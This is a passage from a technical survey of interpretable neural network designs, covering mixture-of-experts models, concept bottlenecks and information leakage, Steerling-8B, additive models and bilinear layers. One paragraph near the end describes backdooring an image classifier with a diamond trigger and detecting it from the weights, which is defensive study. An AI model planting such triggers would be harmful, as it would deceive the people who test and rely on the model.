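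These drops are hard to interpret because Monet models with 1.4 billion parameters score only about 34–35% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, so they had little knowledge to remove. Some domains also have few questions. Each engineering question is worth about 0.7 points, so the 4.1-point drop there came from about six questions.

For comparison, Park and colleagues deleted neurons from a dense model of similar size with the LLaMA architecture. Deleting the neurons assigned to history lowered biology accuracy by 8.0 points, more than deleting those assigned to biology did. But they removed an average of 6% of the dense model's neurons per domain, compared with only 2.2% of Monet's experts, which could explain some of the extra damage.

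A version of Monet trained on code gave much clearer results. The measure here is the share of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts works:

| Experts deleted | Change in that language | Average change in five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 points | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

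This shows that the deleted experts mattered far more for one language than for the others, but they may not each have had a single meaning. A group of experts could be specific to Python even if every member handled several unrelated parts of the language.

Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose router weights correlated with toxic text. On prompts likely to produce such text, removing 4.1% of experts reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark performance. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56% and lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 points.

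In normal use, Monet performs slightly worse than dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, although it has 8–10% more parameters. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt:

| Dense model | Its score | Monet, first and second halves | Monet, left and right parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
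| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

With five worked examples, the better Monet design trailed by 0.7 to 1.7 points. This gap is small, but the removal experiments compared Monet mainly with models not designed for such edits.

### MoE-X and the wide sparse layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, make the neurons readable instead of the experts. Their model, MoE-X, relies on the fact that a mixture layer is mathematically one wide MLP. Let $z^{(j)}$ be the hidden activations of expert $j$ and $V^{(j)}$ its output weights. Placing the experts side by side gives

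$$\sum_j g_j V^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \big[\,V^{(1)} \;\cdots\; V^{(N)}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} g_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ g_N z^{(N)}\end{bmatrix}$$

A layer of eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons, has 16,384 neurons in total. If only two experts run, at most 4,096 neurons are active. A mixture therefore provides the width and sparse activity that help separate features, with less computation than an ordinary layer of the same width.

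Within the selected experts, however, activation functions such as GELU leave nearly every neuron active. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU, which reduced the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to 166.

They also changed the router to choose the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number by treating an expert's input weights as random draws from normal distributions. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights on input $i$, each neuron's input has a mean of $\mu = \sum_i \mu_i x_i$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$. The expected number of active neurons among $D$ is

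$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons, and −2 predicts about 47. The estimates correlated closely with the real counts. A low count doesn't by itself show that an expert is relevant, though, and the experts have to learn to respond sparsely to the tokens they can help with.

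Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that predict chess moves from written games, because the board supplies a list of true features. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each board property, averaged over properties. "Reconstruction" measures how well the neurons recover the board:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
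| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right parts | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from using a mixture at all, since Switch scores almost as well as MoE-X. Part of the gain may come from having more neurons to choose from, because the score uses only the best neuron for each property. The models have equal numbers of active parameters, but MoE-X has four times as many neurons as the dense model. The gain in reconstruction comes mainly from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router. Adding the router raised it to 0.840. Yang and colleagues also started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have helped it.

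Monet scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its shared parts keep the experts from working independently. The result doesn't directly refute Park and colleagues' claims, which concern whole experts in language models, because the test scored hidden activations on chess. But it does show that having more experts doesn't guarantee more readable units.

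For language models, the fairest comparison is again between MoE-X and Switch, since both are mixtures of experts and the mixtures had about 50% more active parameters than the dense models. The medium-sized MoE-X had lower perplexity than Switch on two of four text datasets and higher perplexity on the other two. The small version did worse than Switch on three of the four.

Yang and colleagues then tested how well descriptions of 1,000 neurons fit their activations. They drew the active passages evenly from ten levels of strength, so a description couldn't score well by fitting only the strongest activations. The small MoE-X roughly matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium one did better, though its larger size may account for some of the improvement. The MoE-X scores are for neurons that compute the model's output, while the autoencoder only approximates GPT-2's activations.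 When GPT-2 ran on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of its own activations, its perplexity on web text rose from 22.8 to 31.6.

### Replacing layers in a finished model

Monet and MoE-X both require training a language model with the new layers. Mixture of Decoders, the method in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), instead replaces dense layers of an existing model with mixtures of experts trained to perform the same function. The aim is to get specialised experts while keeping the original model's accuracy. As with the sparse conversion of GPT-2, the interpretability is built in only if people run the converted model.

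These experts were inspected less selectively than Monet's. The researchers examined the first nine by number in versions of GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, and showed tokens that activated them weakly as well as strongly. Some experts responded to punctuation, months or online role-playing games, and the researchers described the specialisation as moderate.

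## Layers tied to named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the engineer lists the concepts before training, and training ties one unit of a chosen layer to each. With sparse neurons, modules and experts, people mostly work out what each part means after training.

### A prediction in two steps

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept values $\hat{c}$, and a predictor $f$ turns those into the final answer:

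$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

To convert an ordinary network, an engineer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept. Each training example needs concept labels $c$ as well as the answer $y$, but the finished model needs only the input. If $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer and $L_C$ the error in a concept, there are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: $g$ minimises $\sum_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)$, and $f$ minimises $L_Y(f(c), y)$ using the true concepts. The predictor doesn't see the encoder's mistakes until the model is in use.
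- Sequential: $g$ trains in the same way, and then $f$ minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$ using the encoder's predictions.
- Joint: both train together and minimise $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)$.

With $\lambda$ near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, it approaches sequential training.

A bottleneck lets a person correct the model in the middle of its computation. Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using the invented formula

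$$\hat{y} = 0.2 + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.8 \times \text{bone spurs}$$

The encoder predicts a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, which gives a grade of 2.3. A radiologist sees that the apparent spurs are a flaw in the image and sets their score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes the model's predicted score for a concept, and it wouldn't work on a network that predicts the concepts as a side task, because that network's grade doesn't depend on them.

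### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The X-ray error is the root mean square error, in grades:

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
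| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays. They suit it well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, every bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network. The network in the last row is the fairest comparison because it also learned from the concept labels, and it beat the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points.

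Building the concepts in made them easier to find. The bottlenecks got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. The bottlenecks were also more accurate when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. In that test, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%.

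To simulate interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts lowered the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and in the bird task the simulation assumed that experts never misjudge a concept. In one joint model with a small $\lambda$, however, supplying the true concepts slightly raised the X-ray error, so its units evidently didn't represent quite what their labels suggested.

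### How a concept score can carry the answer

Most bottlenecks are "soft", meaning that they pass on a score such as 0.98 instead of a plain yes or no. The decimals leave room for leakage, which is information that passes through a concept unit beyond the concept it is labelled with. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so these two concepts can't tell them apart. With invented numbers, a jointly trained encoder could still produce these scores:

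| Image | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.96 | +0.02 | 1, 1 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1, 1 |

A predictor that computes $P(\text{cat}) = \sigma(100 \times (\text{fur} - \text{tail}))$ gives the cat image an 88% probability of being a cat and the dog image 12%. Anyone who checked the concept values would find them almost perfectly accurate.

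Joint training encourages this arrangement. Lowering one score from 0.98 to 0.96 adds only 0.02 to the concept loss, while the loss on the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.13, so the leak lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 27.

It also undermines interventions, because a true correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If someone confirms that the dog has fur and sets that score to 1, the difference becomes +0.02 and the model switches from "dog" to "cat" with 88% confidence.

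### Leakage without joint training

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined bottlenecks using the same bird and X-ray data as Koh and colleagues. It attributed the extra information to joint training and proposed training the encoder without the final labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this isn't enough.

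In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", neither of which was true of any remaining image. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the two concept scores. The true concept labels would give 50% accuracy, but the predictor reached 69%.

The encoder was trained without labels for whether a digit was odd or even, so nothing in its training rewarded leaking that information here. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies among the other digits. The predictor learned to use that variation. Similarly, if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor could mistakenly take this as proof that tremors themselves do.

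Leakage gets worse when the concept list lacks a concept the task depends on. In a second experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model that uses only the true values of the two listed properties can score at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem, because it failed to capture the missing property consistently and sometimes held information about the other two.

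### Hard concepts

The obvious remedy is to allow only yes or no. In the hard bottlenecks that Havasi and colleagues tested, the predictor trains on true yes-or-no labels, so it never learns to read meaning into decimals. But an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately and may report both fur and scales. They therefore also tried an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account:

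$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

On the bird photographs, the results were:

| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row shows leakage most clearly, because that model classified the species correctly four times out of five but almost never predicted every concept correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the sequential and joint soft models got worse, while the hard models improved.

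The apparent success in the last row is hard to interpret because of how the birds were labelled. Koh and colleagues, and Havasi and colleagues after them, used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then output its 112 attributes, which would produce near-identical figures like the 81.4% and 81.7% here. The concepts would then be correct without explaining how the network recognised the bird. The hard models also had a more powerful predictor than the soft ones, which may account for part of their accuracy.

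Hard concepts reduce accuracy or increase computing time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy to the encoder and predictor being unable to exchange information during training. The autoregressive version recovers most of the lost accuracy, but based on Havasi and colleagues' timings, it took about five times as long to train on the bird dataset and seven times as long on hospital records.

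Hard concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than they expected, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, and 112 yes-or-no units can carry up to 112, which leaves plenty of room for leaked information.

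### Side channels and concept vectors

Other remedies give the missing information a place of its own. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that learn whatever the named concepts lack. To measure how much the model needs it, they compute a completeness score from the mutual information $I$:

$$C = \frac{I(y;\, c)}{I(y;\, c, x)}$$

If the concepts provide 1 bit of information about the answer, and the concepts and image together provide 2, then $C = 0.5$ and half of the useful information is not captured by the named concepts. A user can also switch the side channel off and get a less accurate prediction based only on the named concepts.

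Researchers disagree about what adding a side channel gives up. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might encode the same concepts as the bottleneck, so that changing one concept unit would no longer isolate that concept. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* states as fact that interpretability and interventions are lost, citing Havasi and colleagues. But in Havasi and colleagues' experiments, interventions stayed about as effective with a side channel, except on the bird data when only one or two groups of concepts were available. A side channel certainly makes the explanation incomplete, because its units have no names.

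Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single number with a vector. For every concept, the network computes one vector $c_i^+$ for "present" and another, $c_i^-$, for "absent". It then mixes them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-$$

If $p_i$ is 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert can set $p_i$ to 1, so that the predictor receives only $c_i^+$ for that concept. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the predictor learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that their networks are at least as accurate as ordinary ones and gain more from corrections than standard bottlenecks do. One of their tests had 256 classes and only 6 concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 combinations, so a hard bottleneck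 couldn't have told all the classes apart.

The vectors succeed there because they contain information beyond the concept. Both $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ depend on the image, so a concept's vector can contain other clues to the class even after an expert has confirmed that the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count it as a strength that the vectors capture meaning "beyond their ground truth labels", but this is leakage by the definition used here.

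Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the usual loss, which requires that a unit can predict its concept but not that it contain only that concept. They add a penalty on any information a unit keeps beyond its own concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, however, argues that the evidence of harm from leakage is often inconclusive, and that models without any leakage would be impractical because real lists of concepts are incomplete.

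The choice probably depends on what the concepts are for. If people want useful hints alongside an accurate answer, some leakage is tolerable. But if they want to correct the model or find out why it failed, leakage can badly mislead them, as with the invented dog.

### Taking the concepts from a trained model

Incomplete lists are partly a result of where the lists come from. Experts or language models usually write them without knowing which concepts the network can learn. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that language models proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions. Their own method, M-CBM, which MIT News reported on in March 2026, takes the concepts from a classifier that already works:

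1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations.
2. For each entry of the autoencoder, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and ask for a short name that isn't the name of a class.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not.
4. Train a new concept layer to predict these marks from the frozen classifier's activations, and fit a sparse last layer that predicts the class from the concepts.

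The fourth step uses the fitting method of Wong and colleagues. De Santis and colleagues do not use the autoencoder's entries directly as the bottleneck because they regard an entry's name as only a hypothesis about what the entry does. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) give some reason for this caution in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, where they found that most of the autoencoder units they examined in models of images and text were hard to interpret, of little use for steering, or both.

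To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a decision. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to a class score, the first three make up 90% and the first four 96%, so the count is 4. With an average count of 5, accuracy was:

| Images | Original classifier | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
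| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

A control experiment that replaced the concepts with random words shows why the limit on concepts per decision matters. One earlier method, which looked for each concept only in images of the classes it was meant for, almost matched the original classifier with random words. It used only 1.5 concepts per decision, so its concepts were class labels under other names. M-CBM's real concepts clearly beat random words at 3 to 5 concepts per decision, but the difference mostly disappeared at 10 or more.

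De Santis and colleagues say that even their strictest models leak, since random words still do much better than chance. They also point out that only the last layer is readable, so how the network decides that a concept is present remains opaque. GPT-4.1 supplied both the training labels and the labels for checking them. Naming and marking concepts is fairly cheap, at about 16 cents each, or roughly $420 for ImageNet's 2,648.

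### Concept layers in language models

A list of named concepts is unlikely to cover everything a language model needs to predict the next token. Designers therefore add a second path for other information, but it is hard to keep information about the named concepts out of that path.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced CB-LLM. When it classifies text, every prediction goes through the concept layer, and Sun and colleagues report accuracy competitive with ordinary fine-tuned models. When it generates text, the model predicts the next token by combining the concept layer with an unsupervised path that runs beside it. If that path also carried a concept such as "negative review", switching off the concept unit would change little. To prevent this, they use adversarial training, in which a small classifier is trained to detect the concepts in the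 unsupervised path while the path is trained to make it fail. This shows only that one small classifier can't find the concepts there, and the rest of the language model might still be able to.

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack et al., 2025) describes CoCoMix, a method that uses concepts to help a language model learn. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing model. During pretraining, the new model predicts which concepts matter for the next token, compresses its predictions into a vector and mixes that vector into its own hidden states. Tack and colleagues report that a model with 1.38 billion parameters matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. That figure doesn't include the compute used for the existing model and its autoencoder. Later layers can still use the ordinary hidden states, so CoCoMix isn't a true bottleneck. The result shows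 that predicting concepts can improve a language model, at least when the concepts come from another model's features.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built named concepts into the pretraining of a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most of the technical detail comes from the company's report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

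Steerling is a diffusion model trained to restore masked tokens in text. A user can also mask a word in the prompt to see how much it affects the output, without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from training.

The concept labels come from a system called Atlas. According to Guide Labs, Atlas drew hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The company then trained an annotator that assigned these concepts to passages in over a trillion tokens of training text.

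The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It contains known concepts, which training ties to the Atlas labels, and unknown ones, which the model discovers for itself. A residual carries whatever is left. The score of a possible token $y$ is a plain sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{\text{known}} \phi_c(y) + \sum_{\text{unknown}} \phi_u(y) + \rho(y)$$

Each $\phi$ is one concept's contribution, and $\rho$ is the residual. Because the contributions add up, a user can calculate exactly how changing one concept will change the score. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows how to add or suppress a concept in the text by editing the positions that are still masked.

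A single figure for how much of the score "passes through concepts" can mislead, because it combines known and unknown concepts. Suppose a score of 10 consists of 5 from known concepts, 4 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual (invented figures). Then 90% goes through concepts, but only half goes through concepts that had a name before training. Guide Labs says that the share going through concepts instead of the residual rises as models get larger, but this is a share of the final score, not of the computation that produces it. The concept layer has 4% of the parameters, and the other 96% determine which concepts are active. The company doesn't claim that people can understand what those other parameters do.

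Guide Labs says that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. A better test is the company's series of smaller models, trained with and without the layer across a more than thousandfold range of compute. The company reports a small, fixed offset in the "scaling exponents" and concludes that the layer doesn't reduce performance more as compute grows. Whether that follows depends on which exponents it means, because if they describe how fast loss falls with compute, even a small fixed difference would slowly widen the gap.

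In June 2026, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a platform that runs a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, call it "the first inherently interpretable AI platform" and say it can trace outputs to the prompt and the training data. By Guide Labs' own account, the tracing to training data finds passages that the model represents in a similar way, but doesn't show that they caused the output.

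No outside group seems to have published a test of these claims. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, because the score consists of the concepts' contributions. However, a unit may still contain information that its label leaves out. Guide Labs acknowledges this, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of that concept would be correct, but its name would be incomplete.

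The random-word control of De Santis and colleagues would also be informative for Steerling. Suppose a small Steerling trained with shuffled concept labels sent as much of its prediction through the "known" concepts as one trained with the original labels, and performed as well. Then neither the share of the prediction that goes through those concepts nor the model's performance would be evidence that the names are right.

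## Layers whose mathematics can be read directly

Steerling's concept contributions add up exactly, but their names may be incomplete. Other designers restrict the functions a layer can compute, so that a person can work out the layer's effect from its weights. They don't name any concepts in advance.

The mathematics of an ordinary MLP layer is very hard to read directly. With ReLU, each hidden neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each pattern gives the layer a different formula. A layer with 100 neurons can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns. Researchers therefore usually run the network on examples and study its activations, but their findings may not hold for other kinds of input.

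### Additive models and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The simplest restriction is to stop the inputs from interacting. A generalized additive model computes

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve that depends on one input. A model of apartment prices might have one curve for floor area and another for the number of bathrooms, and anyone who has seen both curves knows everything the model does. In a neural additive model, a small network learns each curve. That network may be opaque inside, but it has only one input, so a graph shows its whole behaviour.

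The drawback of additive models is that one input can't change the effect of another. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ be the same for "good", and let $F(x_1,x_2)$ be the model's score. In an additive model, $F(1,1)-F(1,0)$ always equals $F(0,1)-F(0,0)$, so "good" raises the score by the same amount with or without "not". Designers can add a function $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ for each pair of inputs, but a model with 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 of these functions to cover every pair.

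A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) gets around this by stacking additive steps. Each connection has its own learned curve, and each node adds up what it receives:

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

Two such steps are enough to multiply two numbers, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The four inner curves are straight lines, and the two outer curves are parabolas. Someone who saw all six could recognise the multiplication, and a program that searches for short formulas sometimes can too.

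However, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million curves, and seeing each one doesn't show what they do together. Gao and colleagues' survey also cites 2025 work by Hou and others, who found that KANs often need much more computation than ordinary MLPs and train less stably. The KANs also performed worse as the models or the number of inputs grew. On that evidence, KANs are better suited to finding short formulas in data with few inputs than to language modelling.

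### Inside a bilinear layer

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which multiplication is the only nonlinearity. The layer multiplies its input by two matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix:

$$y = P\,\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big]$$

This is close to SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current language models, which also passes one of the two results through a curved function. Without that function, a hidden neuron with weight rows $w$ and $v$ computes a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

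$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

Take two inputs, with $w = (2,1)$ and $v = (1,2)$:

$$(2x_1+x_2)(x_1+2x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2 = x^\top \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 2\end{pmatrix} x$$

The 5 splits evenly because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, which makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix $Q$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and they separate the formula into squares:

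$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

Here the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, so the neuron computes

$$4.5\,\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} - 0.5\,\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}$$

It mainly responds to the sum of the inputs. Dropping the second term changes the output for (1, 0) from 2 to 2.25 and leaves the output for (1, 1) at 9.

The same calculation works for any output of a full layer, since adding up the neurons' matrices gives another quadratic form. The calculation is exact and needs no input data. It is more useful when only a few eigenvalues are large, because a person can study five eigenvectors much more easily than the 512 that a layer with 512 inputs can have.

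### Eigenvectors as pictures

In image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, few eigenvalues were large. Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on handwritten digits and displayed each eigenvector as an image. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors matched features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors were also similar in networks trained from different random starting points, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

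Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability competition. The network had to detect images that resembled either a hidden target picture or its negative. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target. Bilinear layers suit this task unusually well because squaring gives a pattern and its negative the same score. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to solve the competition's original network, but that network wasn't bilinear, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable.

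When the training images contained no added noise, the eigenvectors highlighted stray pixels near the edges that happened to predict the digit in the training set. Using only the weights, Pearce and colleagues designed a mask for edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and adding it made the network misread digits. Researchers could therefore predict a failure from the eigenvectors, as they could from OpenAI's bracket circuit.

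### Bilinear layers in language models

A layer in the middle of a language model doesn't take pixels as input or produce named classes as output, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to supply the input and output features. They then used the bilinear weights to compute how strongly each pair of input features affects an output feature.

Pearce and colleagues' main example comes from a 6-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" when the text contains a negation and the model would otherwise predict a negative word. Neither input is enough alone, so the feature roughly computes their product, $x_1x_2$, which has eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The real feature had two eigenvalues that stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. One input alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and their effects cancel, while the two inputs together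 mostly activate the positive one. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this circuit.

They also tested models with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active. This result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed its reconstruction error. Although the weights of a bilinear layer are exact, reading them this way again requires a post-hoc tool, the autoencoder, which introduces error.

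The layers cost little in performance. Pearce and colleagues compared the final losses of small language models with different gated layers:

| | Bilinear | Gate with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

They also converted TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the curved function from its gates. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy given the same training, and the gap was still shrinking.

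*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) also replaced softmax attention. At 500 million parameters, the resulting models needed about 4% more batches of data to match the loss of ordinary ones. Because of caveats in the comparison, Riggs estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. Even the worst end of that range is a far smaller penalty than that of weight-sparse training.

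### Stacking bilinear layers

A whole model built from bilinear layers is less readable than a single layer. A bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2, and each further layer doubles the degree. With 512 inputs, one output of a single layer has 131,328 possible coefficients. After a second layer the number is about 2.9 billion, and after 12 layers the degree is 4,096. A comment on Riggs' post likewise argues that analysing these models term by term fails because the number of terms grows exponentially.

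Researchers can keep the polynomial in factored form, as a network of small tensors (arrays of numbers with several indices), instead of writing it out. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses this form to find the important directions in a stack of bilinear layers. The paper tests the algorithm on small models. According to the paper, complex interactions across many layers will probably be harder to interpret comprehensively.

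Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the factored form for a narrower purpose, measuring how similar two networks are. They consider random inputs $x$ from a normal distribution and compute

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B(x)\|^2}}$$

The score is 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. It can be computed without sampling. For two quadratic forms with matrices $Q$ and $R$, for example, its numerator is $\mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(R) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(QR)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Deeper networks require a similar calculation for each layer in turn.

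In one test, researchers trained a network to read house numbers, then gave it a backdoor by training it on new images, ten percent of which had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change because those images never contain the diamond. A score computed from the network's weights detected the change and traced it to the output for 9. The researchers also used the score to follow the training of a two-layer language model.

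This is a useful check on a stacked model, but it can be done without understanding the model. The score shows that two networks differ and which output is affected, but not why. It also averages over random inputs, most of which look nothing like images or text, so harmless differences may lower it too.

### B-cos layers

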